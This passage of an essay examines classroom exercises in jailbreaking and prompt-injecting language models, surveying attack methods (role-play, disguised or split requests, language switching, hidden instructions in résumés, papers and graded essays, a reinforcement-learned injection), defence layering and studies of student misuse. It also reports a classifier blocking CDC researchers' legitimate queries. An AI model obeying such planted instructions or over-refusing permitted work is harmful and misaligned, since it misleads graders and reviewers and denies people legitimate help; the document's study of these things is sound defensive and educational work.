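Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave a guest lecture in the same Harvard class. He compared the standards of three fields in a partly joking table, where each number is roughly how many tries an attacker would need.

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2¹²⁸ (the heat death of the universe) | 2¹²⁷ (also the heat death of the universe) |
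| Computer systems | 2³² (winning the lottery on your birthday) | 2²⁰ (a car crash on the way to work) |
| Machine learning | 2¹ (a coin comes up heads) | 2⁰ (always) |

Cryptographers call a system broken if someone finds a way to halve the work an attack needs, even if the remaining work is still impossible to finish. For ordinary computer systems, the line between broken and secure falls somewhere between about a million and four billion tries. In machine learning, according to Carlini, people may call a defence secure if it stops half of all attacks.

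Carlini said that a cryptography journal would reject a paper outright if its evidence was that people on Twitter had tried for a few hours to break the system and failed. He exaggerates, but the complaint is fair because much of the evidence for AI safeguards looks like that. A lesson in which 30 students attack a chatbot for two hours produces similar evidence.

Cryptographers can demand more partly because they build systems from pieces they understand. Carlini said that someone who finds an attack on ordinary software can usually work out how it works within a week, but nobody can explain why some attacks on language models work. Barak added that it is dangerously easy to invent a convincing explanation that then fails on the next model. This is another reason to have students test their explanations of an attack.

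### Why a model that can refuse still complies

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation account for many jailbreaks. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described both in their 2023 paper *Jailbroken*. The models they studied are long out of date, but the two ideas still explain a lot of what students see.

Objectives compete because a developer trains the same model to be helpful and to refuse. Suppose a patron asks the library chatbot for a novel and says the title contains the name of an orange flower. A helpful answer might include "marigold", the word the chatbot was told to keep secret. The librarian could make the secrecy instruction stricter, but the chatbot might then avoid gardening books altogether. The Sapienza students used this conflict whenever they gave Minerva instructions that competed with its safeguards.

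Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes a 2026 study that tested models from three leading companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and found that persuasion techniques known to influence people could also bypass a model's safeguards. A model that responds to reasons and courtesy in normal conversation may also respond to them in an attack.

Carlini gave the Harvard students a related reason for putting a separate filter around a model. A model writes one token at a time, and it is hard to do that well while also censoring the result, whereas a filter only has to censor. He compared the two tasks to thinking of a mean reply and then deciding not to say it.

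Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model understands more kinds of input than its safeguards cover. A model learns many languages, formats and codes from its pretraining text, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. Filters can have the same gap. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one in a chatbot that helps programming students without giving them complete solutions. The filters let through 25% of attacks in English and 73% in Brazilian Portuguese. They stopped every English attempt to give the chatbot a new role, but none of the Portuguese ones. About a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule, although the model behind the filters could read both languages.

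This gap only helps an attacker if the model can decode the disguise. At Sapienza, disguised wording was the least successful family of techniques, perhaps because a small model often fails to decode it. Disguises can also make a stronger model less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks that split a request into pieces and disguised the answer. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

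### Learning to make a model answer "42"

Three students on the Harvard course, Ely Hahami, Emira Ibrahimović and Lavik Jain, tried to automate prompt injection. They gave a model a factual question along with a passage it was supposed to ignore. The passage was meant to make the model answer "42" instead. This is a good proxy goal because a program can easily check for it.

The students started with a collection of attacks, from emotional appeals to fake system messages. They first used a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours the ones that work, and then developed the attacks further with reinforcement learning. Simply ordering the model to answer "42" didn't work, but the success rate rose during training, and the learned attacks became longer and more complicated. Some were attacks a person would be unlikely to think of.

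In the second half of the experiment, the students gave the model more time to reason before answering. In one case they asked it to name the first labour minister under President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina. The model answered "42" with little reasoning but gave the right name with more. Across the experiment, though, extra reasoning reduced the attack success rate by less than the students had hoped and earlier work by Barak had suggested.

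Cakar's account gives no success rates, so we can't tell how much the reasoning helped. One example of a defence stopping an attack is weak evidence that the defence works in general or that the model is safe. Another class could repeat the experiment cheaply with a local model. It would need to use the same attacks and questions at each reasoning setting and report every rate, including the share of questions the model gets wrong when there is no attack.

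### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. Carlini described an automated attack from 2023 that his team developed on Vicuna, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It also worked on much larger commercial models, including GPT-4. On models the team hadn't used to develop it, the attack succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time.

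According to Carlini, attacks transfer between language models because models trained on similar internet text learn similar internal representations, so an attack that exploits one model's representation has a fair chance of working on another. Researchers had seen attacks transfer between much simpler systems, such as handwritten-digit classifiers, for about 20 years.

Keeping a model private protects a company less when attacks transfer from one model to another. In the UC San Diego course, students could use gradients to attack their image classifier but had to attack TritonGPT by typing prompts. An attacker who wants gradients can get them from a downloaded model, practise there without limits or monitoring, and send the company's model only the finished attack.

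Attacks don't always transfer from one model to another. Carlini said that one of his team's attacks, which made ChatGPT reveal its training data, succeeded hundreds of times less often on other models. The basic attack that worked on nine models in the 2025 Gray Swan contest was an exception, and most attacks that students write will probably transfer less well. A class can check by saving its successful attacks and running them on a second local model.

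Models can also have the same weakness even if the same attack doesn't work on all of them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* used an attacking program that revised its attempts based on each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three of their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but took longer.

### Blocking an exploit without fixing the vulnerability

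Carlini also uses the ChatGPT attack to illustrate the difference between a vulnerability, a flaw in a system, and an exploit, a way of using that flaw. His team had been trying to get harmful instructions from the model, a version of GPT-3.5, and noticed that it was producing nonsense. They simplified the prompt and found that a repetitive request made the model print text from its training data at about 150 times the usual rate.

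After the team published this attack, a monitor could stop the model whenever it repeated the same word too many times. Carlini called that a great patch for the exploit, but it didn't fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised some of its training data.

Fixing the vulnerability would mean changing how developers train models. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much any single training example can affect the parameters, so the guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the finished model works. Carlini is optimistic about the technique, but it makes training slower and the model less useful, and developers weren't using it in this form. A simpler fix is to leave sensitive data out. He pointed out that hospitals haven't leaked patient records this way because they haven't released models trained on them.

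The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 led to another patch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Barak worries that prompt injection will be "the buffer overflow of the 2020's". A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrites adjacent memory. Programmers knew about the problem in the 1970s but kept patching individual cases until they accepted that they needed programming languages that prevent it.

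A comparable fix for prompt injection is to keep untrusted text away from anything that can do damage. In a design Carlini presented, one model has permission to act but never reads the untrusted documents, while another reads them but cannot act. In the library, the model that reads patrons' reviews would never receive the word "marigold", so no review could make it reveal the word. Portland State's safer database agent follows the same principle by allowing only one kind of lookup.

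A classroom retest needs more than the original attack, because a fix that blocks only that exact prompt will pass even if a paraphrase would still work. According to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks. A class that already keeps its old attacks as tests can also give another team ten minutes to get around the fix.

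### When layers fail together

If no single safeguard is reliable, a developer can use several, which security engineers call defence in depth. Suppose the library chatbot has two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the second misses 10% of what the first misses, so 1% of attacks get past both. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the second filter adds nothing and 10% still get through. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. For example, if the second filter misses half of what the first misses, 5% of attacks get through.

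Two filters that both check for the spelling "marigold" will both miss a riddle about the word. A third filter of the same kind won't help, but a different kind of check might. When Cunningham and colleagues compared ways of protecting Claude, they found that combining a probe with a separate language model that read the conversation stopped more attacks than combining two separate language models. The probe is a simple calculation on the protected model's own internal activity. Its scores matched the separate model's less closely than two separate models' scores matched each other. The probe also takes very little extra computation, because the protected model has already done most of the computing.

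Maiorano's tutoring chatbot shows how much later layers of defense can matter. His own filters missed 171 of 369 attacks, or 46%. The company hosting the model blocked 71 of those, and the tutor, whose system prompt told it to teach rather than give answers, declined or redirected the other 100. None produced even part of a solution, according to an automated check that could have missed subtle hints. The 46% miss rate alone would therefore badly understate how well the whole system worked, though the result would be worse with a different host or a weaker system prompt.

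These figures all describe attacks written in advance. An attacker who can keep trying will search for the rare input that every layer misses, so even an accurate figure of 1% can understate the risk. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, including combinations, and concluded that stacking more of them doesn't solve the problem. They still thought detectors were useful for stopping unskilled and opportunistic attackers.

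In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that survived 15,000 attacks used ordinary application code to check the model's replies before the user saw them. This result favours a fixed rule outside the model when there is a definite secret to protect. It is less informative about harmful text, which has no fixed wording that a rule could match.

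### What false alarms cost

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter will block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Adding a second filter with the same error rates can make this better or worse, depending on how the developer combines them. The table assumes that the filters' errors are independent.

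| Rule | Harmful requests missed, out of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100 | 9,990 |
| Block if either filter flags the request | 10 | about 19,880 |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 190 | about 100 |

The rule that produced the 1% result also doubles the false alarms. Anthropic's 2026 system partly avoids this problem by running a probe that needs little compute on all traffic and sending anything suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more careful filter. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger a closer check. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the request.

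People notice false alarms. Anthropic admitted that its new classifier for Fable 5 would flag more innocent coding and debugging requests. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that during a hantavirus outbreak Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who presumably had some of the best reasons for asking.

A tutoring chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a student may stop asking questions after an honest one gets blocked. Maiorano compared his filters with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that in his test used GPT-4.1 to check each message. The test had 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions.

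| Defence | Attacks let through | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns only | 69.7% | 0% | under 0.1 ms |
| Maiorano's layered filters | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard, default setting | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, slightly less sensitive | 40.7% | 0% | about 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | about 1,500 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1,700 ms |

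Maiorano's results partly contradict his view that choosing a defense means trading off stopping attacks, allowing honest questions and answering quickly. The permissive version of NeMo Guardrails stopped nearly all the attacks and blocked no honest questions. Its drawbacks are mostly its price and a delay of under two seconds, which many students would accept. Prompt Guard's less sensitive setting also stopped more attacks than his filters did, with no false alarms.

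I wouldn't choose a product from this table, though, and a school shouldn't either. A language model wrote the test questions with human review, and nobody adapted the attacks to each defence. The test had only 111 harmless questions, so a product that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. Attacks also made up 77% of the test, a much higher share than I'd expect from a class. If students asked 1,000 questions and only 20 were attacks, the balanced version of NeMo Guardrails would block about 159 harmless questions to stop those 20.

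A better safeguard can improve safety and reduce false refusals at once, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than earlier models, yet the company's system card reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

### How robust leading models are now

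The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak on the most dangerous subjects, but experts still manage it. Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly.

Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have improved. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. By January 2026, the newest version was flagging only 0.05% of real traffic, with a small fraction of the computing.

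Paid attackers then spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
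|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Newest, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single vulnerability. If the newest version were no better than the previous generation, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and we would still have about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The steady improvement across four versions is more convincing than the final number. It is also more convincing that the new system blocks fewer real users, since a developer can always reduce successful attacks by blocking more of everything.

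OpenAI has reported a similar improvement against cyberattack requests. On its own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also puts classifiers around the model and looks for misuse afterwards, so the 8.5% of requests that the model didn't refuse isn't the share of attackers who would get away with it.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

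Some results look much worse than Anthropic's. In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. These findings needn't contradict the bounty results, because getting some information on a forbidden subject is much easier than getting detailed answers to a whole list of the most dangerous questions.

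### "We broke it in an hour, so safeguards are useless"

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which reliably gives someone harmful and accurate help over many steps, from getting a model to say one toxic thing. Students usually achieve something closer to the second, or extract a harmless word, so a class should check what its attacks achieved before drawing conclusions about robustness.

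After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other factors.

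Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate 0, because every security scanner can already find Log4Shell. Anthropic also excludes attempts to extract Claude's system prompt from the scale, because it publishes those prompts. An attack that extracted "marigold" would score nothing on this scale, however clever it was.

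The scale comes from a company with an interest in low ratings, and people also disagree about the facts. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. An agreed definition of a jailbreak would help both sides.

A safeguard that takes an hour to break can also be useful. It stops people who give up after ten minutes, and on a hosted model it gives the company an hour of suspicious messages to notice. Barak quoted the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who said that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. The argument is much weaker for an open-weight model that someone runs at home, because no company can see the messages.

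Sometimes the students will be right, because whether an hour is good enough depends on what the safeguard has to protect. If the library had put its staff password in the system prompt, an hour would be far too short, since a single leak would expose the password and couldn't be undone. The same prompt might work perfectly well for keeping the chatbot on the subject of books.

### "Nobody broke it, so it is safe"

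The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifiers took an attacker 30 hours to find. Thirty students working for two hours put in 60 hours in total, but each student works for only two. Even a talented, hard-working class could therefore have almost no chance of finding a flaw like that in one lesson.

Even a large test shows only what its participants could find, so it can miss jailbreaks that others would discover. In Anthropic's bounty programme, attackers made 569,000 attempts on the version with two filters in sequence, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all the questions in detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

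An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. One defence in Nasr and colleagues' study runs the model twice with different instructions and compares what it does. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this defence, and 95% with information about how it worked. A teacher who wants a serious test should therefore tell students how the defence works, at least in the second half of the lesson.

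Companies can be tempted to rely on secrecy instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see, then apologised in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said hidden safeguards had let it launch quickly with few false alarms, whereas visible ones are easier to work around and so have to block more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard may go unbroken partly because nobody knows what to attack.

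A class that fails to break its target can still report something true and useful. For the library chatbot, it might write that 30 students made 300 attempts in two hours by typing messages in English, having read the system prompt's rules but not the secret. It might add that no reply contained "marigold" or a hint that two markers recognised. A reader could then see that nobody had tried Portuguese or planted a book review.

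## What students learn and whether the skill is misused

Even an honest class report on the library chatbot may not show what the students learned. Confidence, knowledge, skill and later behaviour are separate outcomes, and a student can gain one without the others. A confident student says she could get "marigold" out of a similar chatbot. A knowledgeable one can explain why the word leaked. A skilled one can find the weakness in a chatbot she has never seen, or repair it. Later behaviour is what a student does months afterwards, when nobody is asking her about security, such as putting a password in her own system prompt or trying her attacks on somebody else's system.

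Most of the published studies measure confidence, which is the easiest of the four to collect and probably the least useful to a teacher.

### What the surveys measured

From late September to early November 2025, 12 girls in a cybersecurity class at the Baldwin School tried to jailbreak language models. Their teacher, Heverin, calls this prompt injection in *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*. He demonstrated some techniques, then gave the class an online platform with several models and had them record their attempts in a spreadsheet.

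The 12 girls' average confidence that they could successfully test an attack rose from 1.08 to 4.75 on a scale that starts at 1, and their confidence that they could describe attacks that work rose from 1.00 to 4.75. The 1.08 average means that eleven girls chose the lowest answer and one chose the next.

Someone who has never heard of prompt injection will say she can't do it, so almost any lesson on the subject would have raised these scores. Heverin had no control group. He also can't separate the effect of attacking from the effect of watching in his survey results, because he demonstrated attacks before the girls tried any. He was both teacher and researcher, and he acknowledges that this may have influenced some of the girls' written reflections. He mentions t-tests but doesn't give their results, which matters less because such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

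The girls' prompts are better evidence than the survey because they show what the girls could do. At first the girls asked outright for a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types. Later they wrote as an invented character or hid the request among harmless ones, and some of these prompts worked. They also noticed that some models resisted attacks that worked on others. They had clearly learned something about attacking models, but Heverin gives no success rate and didn't test whether they could defend one.

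A two-week module for 16 graduate cybersecurity students, published in January 2026, had them attack a custom application that looked up documents and ran on local open-weight models. They averaged 88% on a quiz afterwards, and 90% reported more confidence. The 90% can't be an exact share of the class, since 90% of 16 is 14.4. It could be nine out of ten who answered, a rounded 14 or 15 out of 16, or an average over several questions. In a class this small, each student accounts for more than six percentage points.

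The quiz score is harder to interpret because graduate students in cybersecurity may have already known some of the answers, and a score from after the module can't show how many they knew beforehand.

Students can also pick up the vocabulary without attacking a model. In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) asked 244 students in a problem-solving course at Virginia Tech to describe the security concerns around language models at the start and end of the semester. The course covered these risks through lectures, readings and an assignment on chatbots that imitate famous people in computing. At the end, some students mentioned prompt injection and hallucination (when a model makes up false information), which nobody had mentioned at the start, and fewer students said they didn't know.

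Students can mention a risk without understanding it. One student whose final answer included prompt injection also thought language models were vulnerable because they were open source, which many of them aren't. The researchers gave each answer at most two labels, so when a student added a new concern, an old one might not be counted. They also had no comparison group, and students could easily have heard about prompt injection elsewhere during the semester. Still, the result makes it harder to credit a jailbreak exercise with raising awareness, since lectures may do that too.

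The evidence from Japan is weaker. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week AI safety course in which 35 students attended lectures, discussed cases in groups and planned evaluations, but had no coding labs. Of the 19 students who answered a survey at the end, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims for reasoning about ethics and safety. If all 35 had answered, the share could have been anywhere from 46% to 91%.

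Phan and colleagues did not quiz students before or after the course, and they say the survey can't show what caused any gains. One of the seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is better evidence of skill but only for that group. Some students wanted more technical work. The researchers are considering teacher-led demonstrations of five to eight minutes, which could include a prompt injection.

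### Students who knew better

Students who say they distrust AI may still follow its suggestions. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 61 undergraduates in a security class a coding assistant that they had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The students had to write two short programs, and the instructions didn't mention security.

The assistant suggested a weak form of encryption for one program and, for the other, a way of running system commands that can let an attacker slip in extra ones. Both suggestions ran without errors. Fifty-eight students submitted insecure code for the encryption task, and sixty did for the other.

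Before the tasks, 31 of the students said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, but 28 of them submitted the insecure encryption. Security courses didn't help much either, since 51 of the 61 had completed one.

All three students who avoided the weak encryption came from the distrustful group, and Park and colleagues suggest that distrust may be a useful first step. Three students are too few to show this, because all three would come from that half of the class about one time in eight even if distrust made no difference.

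The students in this study didn't attack a model, so the study can't show whether doing so would have made them more careful. It also had no comparison group using an ordinary assistant, and some students might have written insecure code without bad advice. But the researchers observed what students did when nobody had reminded them about security, which the surveys at Baldwin and Virginia Tech couldn't do. A class that becomes more sceptical on a questionnaire won't necessarily write safer code.

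Afterwards, each student received a report that explained the flaws and revealed the deception. Among the 21 students whose answers the researchers could match across both surveys, the number who distrusted AI-written code rose from 10 to 15. More of them could also give a specific reason, such as the chance that somebody had tampered with the training data. The researchers set no further programming task, so they could not tell whether the new distrust would affect the students' code any more than the earlier distrust had.

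### The case against teaching attacks

Critics argue that these exercises teach a skill some students will abuse, and that the harm will exceed the benefit. Teachers usually reply that the techniques are public, that students learn the norms alongside the attacks, and that defenders need to know how attacks work.

Teaching hacking has raised the same worry about misuse, which Heverin describes as common. Many security courses, including his own, now teach hacking anyway. This shows that teachers consider the risk acceptable, but some students may still have misused what they learned.

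The comparison with hacking also supports both sides. Hacking a computer usually takes technical knowledge, whereas a jailbreak may take only ordinary language. More students could therefore use what they learn in a jailbreak class, but they also need a teacher less.

### How usable is the skill?

Attacks on automated graders are the closest well-studied case of misuse, because students have an obvious reason to try them. Whether the attacks work depends heavily on the grader.

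In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions to award full marks into 144 student and professional papers and ran about 40,000 grading trials. On leading models from late 2025, the instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores rose by more than 10 points when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers. On GPT-4o mini, the small 2024 model behind Hack Your Grade, the instructions raised scores by an average of almost 20 points. A student who practises on a weak model may therefore overestimate how well the same trick works on other models.

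More worryingly, *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found that model graders were highly vulnerable and that simple attacks could work even with defences in place. The study tested five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions.

Differences in method may partly explain why the two results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues mostly used smaller or cheaper models and counted any increase in the score, however small, as a success. They also tried more elaborate attacks, including some that another AI model had improved over several rounds. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple instructions and warn that better ones could have larger effects.

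A school can make an attacker's job much easier by setting up its grader carelessly. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a single forceful instruction raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the grading prompt had no protection. Every essay gained at least two points.

Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) reported some of the most alarming figures in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, with success rates of up to 97% against models that mark code. These figures are best ignored because they withdrew the paper in February 2026 and replaced it with what they call a more rigorous study.

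The skill can be used against some targets, but people don't need a course to acquire it. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports on a study of 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform, at least 1% of which contained hidden instructions for AI systems. The number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, as videos and free templates spread the trick. Some applicants may not have known that their template contained hidden text. The researchers deliberately didn't test whether the instructions worked.

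This only partly supports the reply that the techniques are public. A video gives someone a trick to copy, whereas a class that runs for several weeks also provides practice, feedback and other people's ideas. One of Heverin's students said she had come up with many of her successful strategies herself. If students could learn as much from a video, the class would add little harm but also little benefit.

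### Do students abuse it?

Some students manipulate automated graders without being taught how. In 2020, a 12-year-old in California got 50% for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, and noticed that the mark appeared in less than a second. His mother realised that an algorithm was grading him. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that they worked out how to use keywords to get 100%. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* describes other pupils getting perfect scores by copying the question into the answer box.

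*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024) reports that 47% of the students in one course tried to manipulate the model that marked their work into giving a higher score. Such an attempt isn't always cheating, because a teacher may allow or even invite it.

Anand's course comes closest to showing that an exercise can itself lead to misuse. He had only invited students to persuade his grader, but two projects went as far as real hacking. Such an invitation can go badly wrong when students treat everything around the target as open to attack. The case doesn't show what those students would have done without the invitation.

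Teachers reply that they teach norms along with the attacks. Heverin goes further and argues, based on his students' reflections and interviews, that they became more responsible as their skill grew. One girl said the techniques could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but that "I am very ethical, so everything is okay." Another worried about what somebody with malicious intent might do.

These are good signs, but the girls were talking to their own teacher, and Heverin didn't observe how they used AI after the project. As the students with the poisoned assistant showed, people don't always act on their stated views. Heverin concludes, more carefully than in some of his discussion, that teaching attacks doesn't always encourage misuse. That is probably true, but a course could meet that standard even if several of its students later caused trouble.

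People who know their profession's norms can still break them. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a report of 17 research papers that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. The papers' lead authors came from 14 institutions, and most of the papers were in computer science. Researchers presumably know they shouldn't rig their reviews, but they have a lot to gain from good ones.

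Teaching norms is still worthwhile, but removing the reward for misuse probably does more to prevent it. For example, a teacher who uses an AI grader could have a person check surprising marks and let students practise on a separate grader whose marks don't count.

### Does the harm exceed the benefit?

The exercise is responsible only for the misuse it adds. If *N* students take part, *p*₁ is the share who misuse a model afterwards and *p*₀ is the share who would have done so anyway, then:

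extra cases of misuse = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 8 of every 100 students would misuse a model without the exercise, and 10 would after it. The exercise adds two cases, though a critic could point to all ten. If the norms taught in the class work well enough, the exercise could reduce misuse. Nobody has measured either rate for a jailbreak class.

The harm also depends on what the students practised. The objection is weak against a class that gets a library chatbot to say "marigold", stronger against the Baldwin exercise, in which girls asked for a keylogger, and strongest against an assignment that has 30 students remove a highly capable model's refusals.

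These exercises are useful because defenders need to know about the attacks. In the grading trials, leading models usually resisted hidden instructions but flagged them only 1.4% of the time. A teacher who relies on the model to report this kind of cheating will therefore miss nearly all of it, so someone who knows that such instructions exist has to check the submissions.

These findings don't show that defenders have to learn by attacking. The studies by Heverin, Nizamani and Phan didn't test whether students could protect a system, and the graduate module's quiz and confidence figures don't settle the question either. A supporter of attack exercises could say that Park's students needed more practical teaching than their security courses had given them. A sceptic could answer that any course might fail in the same way once students stop thinking about security.

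Teachers don't need to resolve this before they run a secret-word game, because it takes little time and does little harm. They should have better evidence before they claim a riskier exercise is necessary.

### A trial that could settle more

A better study would randomly assign students to attack a chatbot, watch a teacher attack it, or read about the same attacks. About ten weeks later, all the students would face a system they had never seen.

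The groups should spend the same amount of time on the subject and get the same explanations of why the attacks work. Otherwise, the students who attacked the chatbot might do better because they had an extra hour of teaching. The researchers should ask students not to share materials until the final test, then let everyone try the versions they missed.

| Outcome | Test | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Students rate how sure they are that they could find a weakness in a new chatbot | Before the lesson, just after it and ten weeks later |
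| Knowledge | Students explain in writing why an attack worked | Before the lesson, just after it and ten weeks later |
| Later behaviour | Students build a small AI application for an assignment that doesn't mention security | Ten weeks later, before any other test |
| Skill | Students find a weakness in an unfamiliar system and fix it without breaking the system | Ten weeks later, after the application |

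Of the tests given at ten weeks, the behaviour test has to come first, because taking the others would remind students to think about security. It could follow the method of Park and colleagues, who had ethics approval and told students about the deception afterwards. For example, the assignment could supply a secret key and leave students to decide where to put it.

The later test should use an unfamiliar system that has the same kind of flaw as the classroom chatbot in a different setting. If students first attacked a library chatbot that read poisoned book reviews, the test could use an AI travel agent that reads hotel descriptions and can make bookings. Students would struggle to find the flaw if they had only memorised a successful role-play and didn't understand that untrusted text shouldn't control a model's actions.

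Researchers have already used written explanations at a scale suitable for a trial. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 first-year students at a Finnish university answered the same two open questions before and after a homework task with a small language model. The researchers sorted the answers into eight kinds of explanation to describe how students thought, not to measure how much each one had learned. A trial would therefore also need a marking scheme, and the markers shouldn't know which group a student was in.

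The trial would need far more students than Heverin had. It would take about 64 students in each of the three groups, or 192 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between students). The 244 students at Virginia Tech would be enough, but Baldwin's 12 would give only four per group.

The behaviour test could detect a large improvement with a similar number of students. About 50 per group would probably be enough if 5% of those who read about attacks wrote secure code, roughly as in the poisoned-assistant study, and 25% of those who carried out attacks did.

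If students who watched a teacher attack a model did as well as those who attacked it themselves, a demonstration would usually be the better choice, because it is easier to run safely. If attacking raised only students' confidence, the exercise might do some harm by making them overconfident. If students who attacked were clearly better at fixing an unfamiliar system, that would be the best argument yet for letting students attack models themselves.

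The same trial could also test for misuse. Students could submit a later assignment to an AI grader, although only a human's mark would count, and the researchers could compare how often each group hid instructions in its work. With about 81 students per group, they would probably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 27%. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10%, as in the invented class, would take about 3,200 students per group, so many universities would have to run the trial together.
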